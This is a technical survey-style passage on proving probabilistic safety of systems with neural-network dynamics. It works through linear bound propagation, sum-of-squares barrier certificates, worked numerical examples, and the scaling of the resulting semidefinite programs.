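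Jumps in the enclosure between regions do not affect the safety proof, which uses the enclosure only to check the growth condition one state at a time, not as a model of the system. Mazouz and colleagues impose that condition separately on each region, using that region's bounds. At any state in a region, the network's true output lies between these bounds, so the condition covers it. A state on a shared edge belongs to both regions, and the true output there lies within both pairs of bounds, so either pair would be enough. The proof never compares the bounds of neighboring regions. The barrier function B has no jumps because it is a single polynomial on the whole state space. Kern and colleagues make the same observation for individual activation functions: their piecewise-linear envelopes may also have jumps, which does not affect correctness because an envelope only has to hold at each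 point.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In a network with one hidden layer, the input intervals of the neurons are exact because the inputs are weighted sums of x on a box, but in deeper layers the intervals come from bounds that are already loose. If the example had another neuron, ReLU(f(x) + 0.5), its true input would lie between 0.1 and 1.3, so it would always be active and need no relaxation. But enclosure (b) gives the interval [−0.3, 1.5], so the neuron would count as unstable and its upper line would be up to 0.25 too high. Enclosure (c) gives the exact interval and avoids this error. This is why α-CROWN optimises the slopes for the hidden layers as well as for the output.

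Each layer also multiplies the gaps from earlier layers by its weights and adds new gaps. Optimised slopes slow this growth but do not stop it. Mao and colleagues show that errors can arise between layers even when each layer has the tightest possible convex relaxation. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with two spikes, one along each axis. Any convex description of this shape must include the space between the spikes, which contains the point (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at that point but at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. The best lower bound the relaxation can give is therefore 0, although the function's true minimum is 1. Increasing the weights in the last layer can make this error arbitrarily large.

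### Joint relaxation of several neurons

Relaxing several neurons together can recover relations such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which is enough to give the exact bound of 1 in the example with the maximum. However, Mao and colleagues prove that for every convex relaxation that covers a fixed number of layers at a time, or even a fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, there are networks on which its bounds are off by an arbitrarily large amount. Their theorems, which they also checked by computer in the proof language Lean, leave two ways to get exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network, but their general construction for this already requires the exact bounds, so it is only of theoretical interest. The other is to split the region into pieces. Strong joint relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron ones, and in one example they need exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

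In practice, computing time limits how many joint constraints a verifier can use. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tested a method that adds joint constraints only for groups of two or three neurons, chosen by estimated importance, and bounds the other neurons individually with lines. The number of constraints grows quickly with group size, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz ran 344 robustness queries on small classifiers of handwritten digits, with a limit of just under four hours per query.

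| Relaxation at the start of the proof search | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons only (DeepPoly) | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons has the tightest bounds. On one network, with product and softmax layers, it solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the compromise and 10 for DeepPoly. It took 6,485 seconds on average, while the compromise took 54, and it ran out of time on most of the other networks. These figures cover complete proof searches on networks with hundreds of inputs, so they do not directly give the time needed per region of a dynamics model. They do suggest that, with thousands of regions to bound, joint constraints are practical only if used sparingly.

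Chiu and colleagues instead reduce geometric loss by keeping the set of neuron inputs as the linear image of the previous layer's set, which in the example means working with the diagonal instead of the square. The exact treatment leads to large semidefinite constraints, so they substitute simpler sufficient conditions that can be evaluated on a graphics processor. On five image classifiers, their method raised the share of inputs with a proof by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. However, the inputs varied within a Euclidean ball, which a box fits badly because, in n dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The regions of a safe set are usually already boxes, so the gain there is likely to be smaller, at least in the first layer.

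### The tools in 2026 and their use in control

α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, came first among thirteen tools in the 2026 round of the annual competition for network verifiers, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. α,β-CROWN combines the optimised slopes of α-CROWN with branch and bound, which keeps splitting a problem until the bounds on every part are tight enough. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) contributed an efficient way to split on the sign of individual neurons instead of cutting the input box. (Its β is unrelated to the β of the growth condition.) Later additions include cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and branching for activation functions other than ReLU.

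Verifiers use much of this power to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain output always stays positive. A barrier program needs the lines themselves, and branch and bound does not return one better pair of lines for the whole region. But it can improve a pair whose slope is already fixed. If A is the chosen slope, the best offsets are the smallest and largest values of f(x) − Ax on the region, which these tools can bound. With slope 0.6 in the example, f(x) − 0.6x lies between 0 and 0.2, which gives enclosure (d). The splitting happens inside the verifier, so it adds no regions to the sum-of-squares program.

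Li and colleagues' tutorial for control engineers shows how to use α,β-CROWN to compute reachable states and to check given stability and barrier conditions. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, well above the number of regions Mazouz and colleagues used for the cart and pole, so computing the linear bounds is unlikely to be the slow part of the method today.

Linear bounds are now fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou use CROWN bounds to enclose the states that a system with a learned model can reach, and a planner accounts for these sets whenever it replans. They tested the method on pushing tasks and quadrotors, including real hardware, with up to 72 dimensions. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation along a planned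 path and uses a verifier's linear bounds to bound the resulting error. The controller handled systems with up to 168 state variables and recomputed its policy up to 67 times a second. Both methods need bounds only near the path the system is about to take, whereas a barrier function has to satisfy the growth condition on the whole safe set. The number of fixed-size boxes needed to cover that set grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

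## Putting the bounds into the sum-of-squares program

For every region q, bound propagation gives two linear functions, L and U, with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in q. Mazouz and colleagues put these functions into the sum-of-squares program of Santoyo and colleagues by replacing the growth condition, the only constraint that contains f, with a separate constraint for each region. The conditions on the whole state space, the initial set and the unsafe set stay the same.

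### The network's output as a free variable

To keep the growth condition polynomial, Mazouz and colleagues write y for the network's output and treat it as a new variable with as many components as the state. All the program knows about y is that it lies between the two bounds. The growth condition on region q becomes

E[B(y + v)] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in q and every y with L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)

The new condition is stricter than the original because, at each state, it must hold for every output that the bounds allow, not just the network's actual output.

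The average over the noise works as it did for polynomial dynamics, with y in place of f. If B contains the term x₁²x₂² and the two noise components are independent with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the average of that term is (y₁² + σ₁²)(y₂² + σ₂²). If the components have covariance c, the average also includes 4c·y₁y₂ + 2c². In both cases the average is a polynomial in y.

Avoiding the new variable by checking only the two extreme outputs, y = L(x) and y = U(x), is not safe in general. B need not be convex, so it may be higher at an output between the bounds than at either bound.

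To require the condition only where it should hold, the program uses multipliers, as before. Let h_q(x) ≥ 0 describe the region. The constraint for region q is that

B(x) + β − E[B(y + v)] − λ·h_q(x) − Σᵢ μᵢ·(Uᵢ(x) − yᵢ)(yᵢ − Lᵢ(x))

is SOS in x and y together. Its parts are:

- B(x) + β − E[B(y + v)] is the slack in the growth condition, which has to be non-negative.
- λ·h_q(x) confines x to the region, with one such term for each inequality that describes it.
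- The sum confines y to the enclosure, with one product and one multiplier μᵢ for each component of the output.

The program minimises η + βN subject to this constraint for every region, the three unchanged constraints, and the requirement that all multipliers are SOS. The regions share B, η and β, but each has its own multipliers. The coefficients of L and U are fixed before the solver starts, so no two unknowns multiply each other and the program is still an SDP.

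### Why the guarantee covers the real network

Suppose the solver has found B, β and multipliers that satisfy the constraints. Take any safe state x. It lies in some region q, so h_q(x) ≥ 0. Now set y = f(x). Because the linear bounds are valid on q, both Uᵢ(x) − yᵢ and yᵢ − Lᵢ(x) are non-negative for every i, and so is their product. The multipliers are SOS and therefore non-negative too. The whole expression is SOS, hence non-negative at the point (x, f(x)), and moving the multiplier terms to the other side gives

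B(x) + β − E[B(f(x) + v)] ≥ λ·h_q(x) + Σᵢ μᵢ·(Uᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x))(fᵢ(x) − Lᵢ(x)) ≥ 0

This is the growth condition for the network itself at x. Since the regions cover the safe set, the condition holds at every safe state, and the safety bound follows.

The proof uses only one fact about the network, that its output lies between the bounds. The same certificate is therefore valid for every other function inside the enclosure, and even for a system that switches from one such function to another at each step. Mazouz and colleagues rely on this in their toolbox StochasticBarrier.jl, which reads the regions and the coefficients of the bounds from a file and never loads a network. One of their test cases is a wheeled robot with a switching controller and known equations of motion, which the program handles the same way as a network. However, β has to cover the worst function in the enclosure, which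 may behave much worse than the network.

### Why the bounds enter as a product

On the region, where L(x) ≤ U(x), the inequality (U(x) − y)(y − L(x)) ≥ 0 holds exactly when y lies between the bounds. The two factors cannot both be negative there, because y would then lie above U(x) and below L(x). Outside the region the lines may cross, and the product is then also positive in the wedge beyond the crossing, as happens for enclosure (c) at x = −3. This cannot invalidate the certificate, because the proof only uses points inside the region.

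One could instead give U(x) − y ≥ 0 and y − L(x) ≥ 0 a multiplier each. With B = x², however, the slack contains −y², and something has to cancel it. The product contains −y² as well, and because the program subtracts it, a constant multiplier greater than 1 is enough. Constant multipliers on the two linear inequalities produce no y² term at all. They would have to be quadratic, as the identity

(U − L)(U − y)(y − L) = (U − y)²(y − L) + (y − L)²(U − y)

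shows: the squares on the right are the multipliers needed to rebuild the product.

The same count of powers shows a slip in the published theorem. Mazouz and colleagues write the multipliers as polynomials in x alone, and the toolbox paper repeats this. For fixed x and a barrier of degree 4, the slack falls like −y⁴ as y grows, while the subtracted products add back only a multiple of y². The expression becomes negative for large y, so it cannot be SOS. Multipliers in x alone can work only for barriers of degree 2, yet the experiments use degree 4. For degree 4, the μᵢ must depend on y as well. The proof above does not change, since it only needs the multipliers to be non-negative. The toolbox's default multiplier degree of 2 is just high enough, because a quadratic multiplier times a quadratic product has degree 4.

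With multipliers in both variables, Putinar's theorem applies to each region. It needs a bound on the size of x and y, and the constraints contain one:

½(U² + L²) − ½y² = (U − y)(y − L) + ½(y − U − L)²

The right-hand side is the product plus a square, and the linear functions U and L are bounded on a box, so y is bounded too. Therefore, if B satisfies the growth condition over the enclosure for some β, multipliers of some finite degree prove it for any slightly larger β. Raising the degree can thus remove nearly all of the loss from the SOS multipliers, but not the loss from the enclosure.

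The region multiplier λ matters when a bound is steep. Suppose U(x) = 1.1x on the region from 0 to 0.5. With B = x², the rise y² − x² is at most 0.0525 in that region, but it grows without limit as x increases beyond it. Without λ to confine x to the region, no β would satisfy the constraint. Steep bounds are common because networks often stretch distances somewhere in the safe set, even when the system as a whole is stable.

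### An unsafe set in pieces

The outside of a box is not convex, so it should not be described by a list of inequalities that must all hold. For the safe set [−1, 1], the unsafe states satisfy x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. Listing both inequalities together requires x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, which no state satisfies. The program could then accept a function that is low everywhere as a false proof of perfect safety.

In one dimension, the single inequality x² − 1 ≥ 0 describes both sides of the interval [−1, 1]. In two or more dimensions, no list of polynomial inequalities describes the outside of a box exactly. One of the polynomials would have to change sign across an edge of the box, and therefore also across the rest of the line containing that edge. The rest of that line lies in the unsafe set, where the polynomial must not be negative.

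The remedy is to write the unsafe set as a union and to impose B ≥ 1 on each piece. The outside of a box with n dimensions is the union of 2n half-spaces, one beyond each face, and each is the solution set of one linear inequality. The pendulum has two state variables and needs four such constraints, and the cart and pole needs eight. The pieces overlap near the corners, which does no harm. In the example with B = x², the two constraints are

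x² − 1 − 2(x − 1) = (x − 1)² and x² − 1 − 2(−1 − x) = (x + 1)²

so the constant multiplier 2 works for both sides.

StochasticBarrier.jl treats everything outside the user's domain as unsafe and lets the user add boxes inside the domain, such as obstacles, as further unsafe pieces. Amorese and Lahijanian likewise impose one set of constraints per box in their alternative to sums of squares. Obstacles are easy to encode this way, but it can be hard to fit a polynomial around them. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) tested a two-dimensional linear system with a non-convex safe set. Even a polynomial barrier of degree 30 guaranteed only a 0.075 probability of staying safe over ten steps, while other kinds of barrier reached 0.93. The system contained no neural network, so the whole loss came from forcing a single polynomial to be high on the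 unsafe pieces and low close by.

### The worked example

The example network is f(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(−x). Let the safe set be [−1, 1], the initial set [−0.1, 0.1] and the standard deviation of the noise 0.1, and fix B(x) = x². The largest value of B on the initial set is η = 0.01. Since E[(y + v)²] = y² + 0.01, the growth condition is

y² + 0.01 ≤ x² + β

and the smallest β for an enclosure is 0.01 plus the largest value of y² − x² on it. For a given x, y² is largest at the end of the permitted interval that is farther from zero. In enclosures (a) to (d), the overall maximum lies on the upper bound.

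With the intervals of (a), the worst case is x = 0 and y = 0.8, so β = 0.65. For (b), the upper line is 0.6x + 0.4, and

(0.6x + 0.4)² − x² = 0.25 − 0.64(x − 0.375)²

The maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.375, so β = 0.26. The same steps give the other rows of the table. A negative safety bound guarantees nothing, so the table lists it as 0.

| Enclosure | Worst point (x, y) | β | Safety bound, N = 1 | Safety bound, N = 10 |
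|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Intervals | (0, 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0 |
| (b) Lines, both α = 1/2 | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0 |
| (c) Lines, both α = 0 | (0.19, 0.48) | 0.2005 | 0.79 | 0 |
| (d) Best single pair of lines | (0.1875, 0.3125) | 0.0725 | 0.9175 | 0.265 |
| (e) Split at 0 | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The network moves every state at least 20 per cent closer to zero, and the system's chance of leaving the safe set within ten steps is below one in a million. Yet three of the five enclosures give no guarantee over ten steps. At the worst point of (b), the network's true output is 0.3, but the program has to allow for 0.625.

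Enclosure (e) is exact, so the 0.11 missing from its bound comes from the barrier. B = x⁴ is a better barrier here. It has η = 0.0001, and the smallest β over the enclosure falls to about 0.0009 for (e), 0.024 for (d) and 0.093 for (c). The bounds for ten steps rise to 0.99, 0.76 and 0.07. Enclosures (a) and (b) still give no guarantee. In practice, the solver computes the coefficients of B, taking all regions into account together.

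All regions must share one β, so β equals the largest β_q. Suppose the cut is at 0.5 instead of 0, again with B = x². In the right-hand region, the bounds are exact and B falls by at least 0.08 per step on average. In the left-hand region, from −1 to 0.5, the upper bound is 0.8(x + 1)/3, which gives β_q ≈ 0.087. The shared β is therefore about 0.087, which lowers the ten-step guarantee from 0.89 to about 0.12.

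### A certificate for enclosure (b)

The values of β in the table come from calculus, whereas the program has to produce a sum of squares. For (b), it can take λ = 0 and a constant μ = 25/12. Write t = y − 0.6x, the height of the output above the line 0.6x. In this variable the enclosure is simply −0.2 ≤ t ≤ 0.4, and the expression that must be SOS is

x² + 0.26 − (y² + 0.01) − (25/12)(0.4 − t)(t + 0.2)

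Substituting y = t + 0.6x and collecting terms gives

1/12 − (5/12)t + (13/12)t² + (16/25)x² − (6/5)xt

With the monomial list z = (1, x, t), the Gram matrix is

```
          1/12      0      −5/24
G  =       0      16/25    −3/5
         −5/24    −3/5     13/12
```

To see that G is positive semidefinite, complete the squares:

zᵀGz = (1/12)(1 − (5/2)t)² + (16/25)(x − (15/16)t)²

Expanding this expression gives every entry of G. Both coefficients are positive, and the identity still holds when any three numbers replace 1, x and t, so uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every vector u.

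Both squares are zero at t = 0.4 and x = 0.375, the worst point in the table. The product is also zero there, because y lies on the upper line, and the slack is β − 0.26. No choice of multipliers can compensate for a negative slack at that point, so 0.26 is the smallest β possible in any certificate for B = x² and enclosure (b).

The multiplier has to fit. With μ = 2, the smallest β that keeps the matrix positive semidefinite is 0.2614, and with μ = 3 it is 0.313. With μ = 25/16 or less, no β works, because the products no longer outweigh the −y² in the slack. This is why the solver must search for the multipliers together with B and β. For (a), (c) and (d), constant multipliers also reach the values in the table. In (a), for instance, μ = 4/3 leaves

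x² + (1/3)(y − 0.8)²

### Interval bounds and what they discard

Mazouz and colleagues also give a cheaper variant in which constants take the place of the linear functions L and U. The certificate for (a) shows where the saving can come from: it is a polynomial in x plus a polynomial in y. When the limits on y do not depend on x, one can introduce a number τ for each region and split the constraint in two:

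- τ − E[B(y + v)] − Σᵢ μᵢ(Uᵢ − yᵢ)(yᵢ − Lᵢ) is SOS in y
- B(x) + β − τ − λ·h_q(x) is SOS in x

The first line bounds the average of B after the step, and the second compares that bound with B before the step. Each line has half as many variables as the joint constraint.

Intervals do not link a state to its own output, so the program must pair the lowest B in the region with the worst output from anywhere in it. This can loosen the result even when the linear bounds describe the network exactly. In (e), the right-hand region has f(x) = 0.8x, and linear bounds give β_q = 0.01. The interval there is [0, 0.8], so the program must allow an output of 0.8 at x = 0, and β_q rises to 0.65. The cut at zero, which removed all the error from the linear bounds, therefore does not help the interval bounds.

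The joint constraint avoids this by requiring the point (x, y) to lie in a strip around the graph of f. Converting the linear bounds to intervals afterwards can give a worse result than using intervals from the start. The lines of (b) span −0.8 to 1.0, which gives β = 1.01, compared with 0.65 for the direct intervals of (a).

Interval bounds improve when the regions are small, because B then varies little within each one. Ten equal regions of width 0.2 give β = 0.0804. The worst region is from 0.4 to 0.6, where the output can be as high as 0.48. The excess over 0.01 shrinks with the square of the width, so a hundred regions give β = 0.0107 and a safety bound of 0.883 over ten steps. Linear bounds give a slightly higher safety bound with two regions.

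### Slopes that suit the barrier

Enclosures (b) and (c) are equally wide on average, but (c) gives the smaller β. Setting α₂ = 1 and leaving α₁ at 1/2 keeps the average width the same but raises β to 0.454. Average width is therefore a poor guide to how small β will be. The position of the slack matters more, because a high output raises β much more at states where B is low than at states where B is already high.

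In this example, (c) also has the best worst-case values, the usual aim of α-CROWN, so the standard choice of slopes happens to be the right one. A slightly different network reverses the outcome. Let

f(x) = 0.6·ReLU(x) − 0.6·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which is zero for negative x, rises to 0.3 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat. Keep the same sets, noise and barrier, and cut the safe set at zero. On [−1, 0] the bounds are exact and β_q = 0.01. On [0, 1] only the second neuron is unstable. Its lower line has a free slope α, so the upper bound on the network is

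f(x) ≤ 0.6(1 − α)x + 0.3α

and the lower bound is 0.3x. The average of the upper bound over the region is 0.3 for every α. A search for the lowest maximum chooses α = 1, which gives the constant 0.3, the exact maximum of f. But this bound allows an output of 0.3 at x = 0, where B is zero, so β = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and over ten steps the guarantee is gone. With α = 0 the upper bound is 0.6x. Its maximum is twice as high, but it is exact near zero, where exactness counts. Then y² never exceeds x², β is 0.01, and the safety bound is 0.89.

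The semidefinite program cannot optimize over α, because unknown slopes would multiply the unknown μᵢ and the problem would no longer be convex. One workaround is to alternate between solving for B with fixed slopes and adjusting the slopes for that B. Another is to give the program several pairs of lines for the same region, each with its own product and multiplier. The proof still holds because the network satisfies all the inequalities at once, and β is never worse than with the best single pair. In the last example, supplying both upper bounds, 0.3 and 0.6x, is enough to get β = 0.01. Each extra pair adds one more multiplier per state variable to that region's constraint.

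## What sets the size of the program, and how to shrink it

Each region adds one growth constraint to the program. The size of that constraint depends only on the number of state variables n and the barrier's degree m. Its polynomial has 2n variables, half for the state x and half for the output y. If the multipliers have degree m − 2, their products with the quadratic inequalities have degree m, like the barrier. The Gram matrix then has one row for each monomial of degree up to m/2, and comparing coefficients gives one equation for each monomial of degree up to m:

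rows = C(2n + m/2, m/2)

equations = C(2n + m, m)

For degree 4, the formulas are C(2n + 2, 2) and C(2n + 4, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 5 rows, 15 equations | 15 rows, 70 equations | 35 rows, 210 equations |
| n = 4 | 9 rows, 45 equations | 45 rows, 495 equations | 165 rows, 3,003 equations |
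| n = 6 | 13 rows, 91 equations | 91 rows, 1,820 equations | 455 rows, 18,564 equations |

Much of this size comes from y. If the dynamics are known and linear, the growth condition is a polynomial in x alone. For n = 4 and degree 4, its Gram matrix then has 15 rows instead of 45, and one such constraint covers the whole safe set. With a network, a four-dimensional system needs a 45-row constraint in every region, which is as large as the single constraint for an eight-dimensional linear system.

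These formulas do not depend on the number of neurons, which is why the method is tractable. A network with five layers of 512 neurons gives a program of the same size as a network with one neuron, if n, m and the number of regions are the same. If every neuron had its own variable, a dense Gram matrix for the same degree would have more than three million rows. However, a larger network takes longer to bound, and its looser bounds may require smaller regions.

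The number of regions |Q| is the other factor. A uniform grid with k cells along each axis has kⁿ cells, so ten cells per axis means 100 regions for n = 2, 10,000 for n = 4 and a million for n = 6. Mazouz and colleagues used 3,840 regions for the cart and pole, which is equivalent to fewer than eight per axis. Halving the cell width along every axis would multiply the number of regions by 16.

### How the solver's work grows

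By default, StochasticBarrier.jl passes its programs to Mosek, an interior-point solver. Such a solver keeps every matrix strictly positive definite as it moves towards the optimum, usually in a few dozen iterations. Most of the work in each iteration is solving a linear system with one row per coefficient equation. For a dense system of M rows, the time grows with M³ and the memory with M².

With 3,840 regions and 495 equations each, M is about 1.9 million, and a dense system would need about 29 terabytes of memory. But equations from different regions share only the unknowns η, β and the coefficients of B, which total 72 for n = 4 and degree 4. A solver that uses this structure can eliminate each region's 495 equations separately and then solve a small system for the 72 shared unknowns. The work then grows only linearly with |Q|, and the memory falls to about 2 megabytes per region, or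 7.5 gigabytes in total.

Published timings do not show clearly how close solvers come to this. When Mazouz and colleagues doubled the number of regions for the pendulum network, solving took about five times as long with a barrier of degree 4. In their later toolbox tests with degree 2, doubling the regions made solving take 1.5 to 2.7 times as long. Memory also limits the degree. At degree 6 and n = 4, each region's block takes about 72 megabytes, so 2,400 regions need about 170 gigabytes. Mazouz and colleagues ran out of memory at this size on the unicycle, using a computer with 128 gigabytes.

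The shared unknowns are few, but they prevent the program from splitting into independent parts. Solving for the coefficients separately in each region would produce thousands of different polynomials. The growth condition compares B at a state in one region with B at next states that may lie in any other region, so all regions must use the same function.

### Fixing the barrier

Once B is fixed, each region has its own small, independent program that minimises β_q, and β is the largest β_q. These programs can run in parallel and need little memory, so one can find B on a coarse partition and then recompute β on a much finer one. However, B stays fixed during this second step, and a barrier chosen for loose bounds may be a poor choice for tight ones. In that case, it is worth solving the joint program again.

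Once B is fixed, sums of squares are no longer necessary either. In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) checked neural-network barriers with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on systems with known equations. They divided both the state space and the noise into cells and used linear functions to bound B before and after a step. A linear program for each cell then gave the largest increase in B that these bounds allow. Mazouz and colleagues later tested such barriers with the pendulum network as the dynamics.

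For a fixed polynomial B, a network verifier could also bound E[B(f(x) + v)] − B(x) directly, as a single function of x. This would remove the variable y, and the verifier could do any further splitting internally. In the worked example with B = x², the true maximum of this function is 0.01, compared with 0.26 for enclosure (b). Tools that can bound products, such as α,β-CROWN, support the operations this requires, but no one seems to have published a barrier computed this way for a network model.

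Fixing B can also help to solve the joint program. Each constraint allows a convex set of values for the shared unknowns. By Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets, at most as many constraints as there are shared unknowns are needed to determine the optimal value of η + βN. For n = 4 and degree 4, that means at most 72 constraints out of thousands. Nobody knows in advance which ones, but they can be found by trial:

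1. Solve the program with a few regions.
2. Fix B and compute β_q for all the regions left out.
3. Add the regions whose β_q exceeds the current β, and repeat until there are none.

The final answer is optimal for the full program. This is a standard technique in convex optimisation, though apparently untested on network barriers.

### Splitting where β_q is largest

Since β is the largest β_q, splitting a region with a smaller β_q leaves the guarantee unchanged as long as B is fixed. The worked example shows how much work we save by splitting only the worst region, the one with the largest β_q. We start from the partition with a cut at 0.5, keep B = x² and slopes of zero, and halve the worst region at each step.

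| Regions | Worst region | β | Safety bound, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.84 |
| 5 | −0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.87 |

Halving every region in each round would have given the same bounds with 16 regions instead of 5. With B = x², the bound cannot rise above 0.89, the value for exact bounds, so only a different B can raise it further.

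It therefore helps to check whether a large β_q comes from loose bounds or from a real increase in B. Mathiesen and colleagues do this by computing an upper and a lower bound for each region. They discard regions that cannot contain the extreme value, halve the rest, and stop when the two bounds are close enough. Like Li and colleagues, they choose which edge to cut by weighting each edge's length by the slopes of the linear bounds. The verifier in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) works on simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles. It tests both the condition and its negation on each simplex, and cuts the longest edge only if neither test succeeds. If the negation holds, the condition is violated and further splitting cannot change that.

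Amorese and Lahijanian combine splitting with re-optimisation for polynomial systems. They take an existing barrier, find the region where a constraint holds by the smallest margin, and try splitting that region along each dimension. When the number of constraints reaches a set limit, they solve for a new barrier on the refined partition. The same loop would work for network models, but StochasticBarrier.jl uses a grid.

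Bounds recomputed on a smaller region are usually tighter, but this is not guaranteed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proves for its own relaxation that refinement never loosens the enclosure. CROWN has no such guarantee when it picks slopes by a rule of thumb. Keeping the parent region's lines as a second pair of bounds is a simple safeguard against loosening.

### Smaller constraints

Interval bounds are the simplest way to make each constraint smaller, since they separate x from y. For n = 4 and degree 4, each part has 15 rows and 70 equations, which reduces the solver's work per region by a factor of roughly a hundred. For the same total work, the regions can therefore be about three times narrower in each direction. As the one-dimensional example showed, that may not be enough to match linear bounds, so intervals make most sense where the linear bounds are nearly flat.

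A convex barrier offers a way to keep the linear bounds without the variable y. If B is convex, the average E[B(y + v)] is convex in y, so its maximum over the box between L(x) and U(x) is at a corner. Each corner takes either the lower or the upper bound for every output, and is therefore a linear function of x. The joint constraint can be replaced by 2ⁿ constraints in x alone. In enclosure (b) there are two corners, and the upper one gives

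x² + β − 0.01 − (0.6x + 0.4)² = 0.64(x − 0.375)² + β − 0.26

This proves β = 0.26 at once, with no multiplier. For n = 4 there are 16 constraints with 70 equations each. The total of 1,120 equations is more than the joint constraint's 495, but small blocks take so much less computation that the work falls roughly tenfold. Each added state variable doubles the number of corners, so the advantage is gone by about eight to ten variables.

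One more SOS constraint for the whole program, on the second derivatives of B, can enforce convexity. The set where B is below 1 must then be convex, which is compatible with a box-shaped safe set but means the set cannot bend around an obstacle. For network models, the corner method seems to be only a possibility so far.

Sparsity is harder to exploit. Apart from the multiplier terms, the joint constraint is a polynomial in x plus a polynomial in y. But the products with L and U link each output to every state variable that affects it, and the mixed terms of B link the outputs to one another, so in general all the variables are connected. Restricting B to a sum of single-variable functions separates the outputs, and for n = 4, four Gram matrices with 21 rows each can then replace one with 45. But such a barrier cannot include a term like angle times velocity. This is a serious loss for a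 pendulum, because a large angle is much more dangerous when the pendulum is moving outwards than when it is returning. Symmetry, another common way to break up Gram matrices, is rarely exact in a trained network.

### Diagonally dominant matrices

Another option is to replace the semidefinite condition on the Gram matrix with a stricter one that is easier to check. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite. Ahmadi and Majumdar, in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017), use this condition to turn an SOS program into a linear program. Their second, less strict condition allows the rows and columns to be rescaled by positive factors first, and gives a second-order cone program, which is still considerably easier to solve than an SDP. Neither condition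 changes the number of coefficient equations, but for fixed degree the size of both programs is polynomial in n (*Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming*, 2018).

*A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes the results as feasible but possibly suboptimal. The loss can be calculated by hand for enclosure (b), with B = x² and constant multipliers. The loss depends heavily on the choice of variables, although that choice makes no difference to an ordinary SOS program. The last column of the table uses t = y − 0.6x, as in the earlier certificate for (b).

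| Condition on the Gram matrix | Type of program | Smallest β, variables x and y | Smallest β, variables x and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive semidefinite | SDP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Scaled diagonally dominant | Second-order cone | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Diagonally dominant | Linear | 0.81 | 0.33 |

With x and y, the linear program gives a worse result than interval bounds, which gave β = 0.65. Replacing y with t removes most of the loss. For a network, it is therefore better to measure each output from the middle of its enclosure in each region.

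Amorese and Lahijanian also point out that diagonally dominant programs, unlike SOS programs, need not converge to the true optimum as the degree rises, and cite a 2017 counterexample by Josz. They mention one use of the method for control barrier functions, by Pond and Hale, but it appears to be untested for network dynamics.

Linear programs don't always take less computation in practice. Amorese and Lahijanian tested a different linear formulation, based on Bernstein polynomials, in which a polynomial's Bernstein coefficients bound its values on a box. In a simple three-dimensional problem, it needed 216,000 constraints to reach a safety bound of 0.732. An SOS program with a similar running time reached 0.996 using about 5,000 constraints.

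### First-order solvers and graphics processors

First-order solvers avoid the large linear system that interior-point methods solve. They alternate between restoring the coefficient equations and moving each Gram matrix to the nearest positive semidefinite one, which takes an eigenvalue computation. This is quick for a matrix with 45 rows, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of such matrices at once. The solver can also give each region its own copy of B's coefficients and add a step that gradually makes the copies equal.

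Several recent SDP solvers run on graphics processors. Many of them are designed for problems with one very large matrix and a low-rank solution, whereas a barrier program has thousands of small matrices. Their speed on other problems is therefore weak evidence of how fast they would solve a barrier program.

Accuracy is the greater concern, because first-order methods reach a rough solution quickly but then improve it slowly. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, β may have to be below 0.00004, so an error of 0.0001 in the constraints would make the result useless. It would be sensible to find a candidate B with a first-order solver and then compute each β_q with an interior-point solver. This, too, has not yet been tried on network models.

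### Choosing the degrees

A higher barrier degree gives B more freedom to stay low around the initial set and rise before the edge of the safe set. On the pendulum network, the degree mattered more than the number of regions. In the toolbox tests of Mazouz and colleagues, a barrier of degree 2 guaranteed a safety probability of 0.93 with 120 regions and 0.94 with 480. In their earlier paper, degree 4 reached 0.999 with 120 regions, even though the initial set was larger. For the unicycle, neither degree gave any guarantee.

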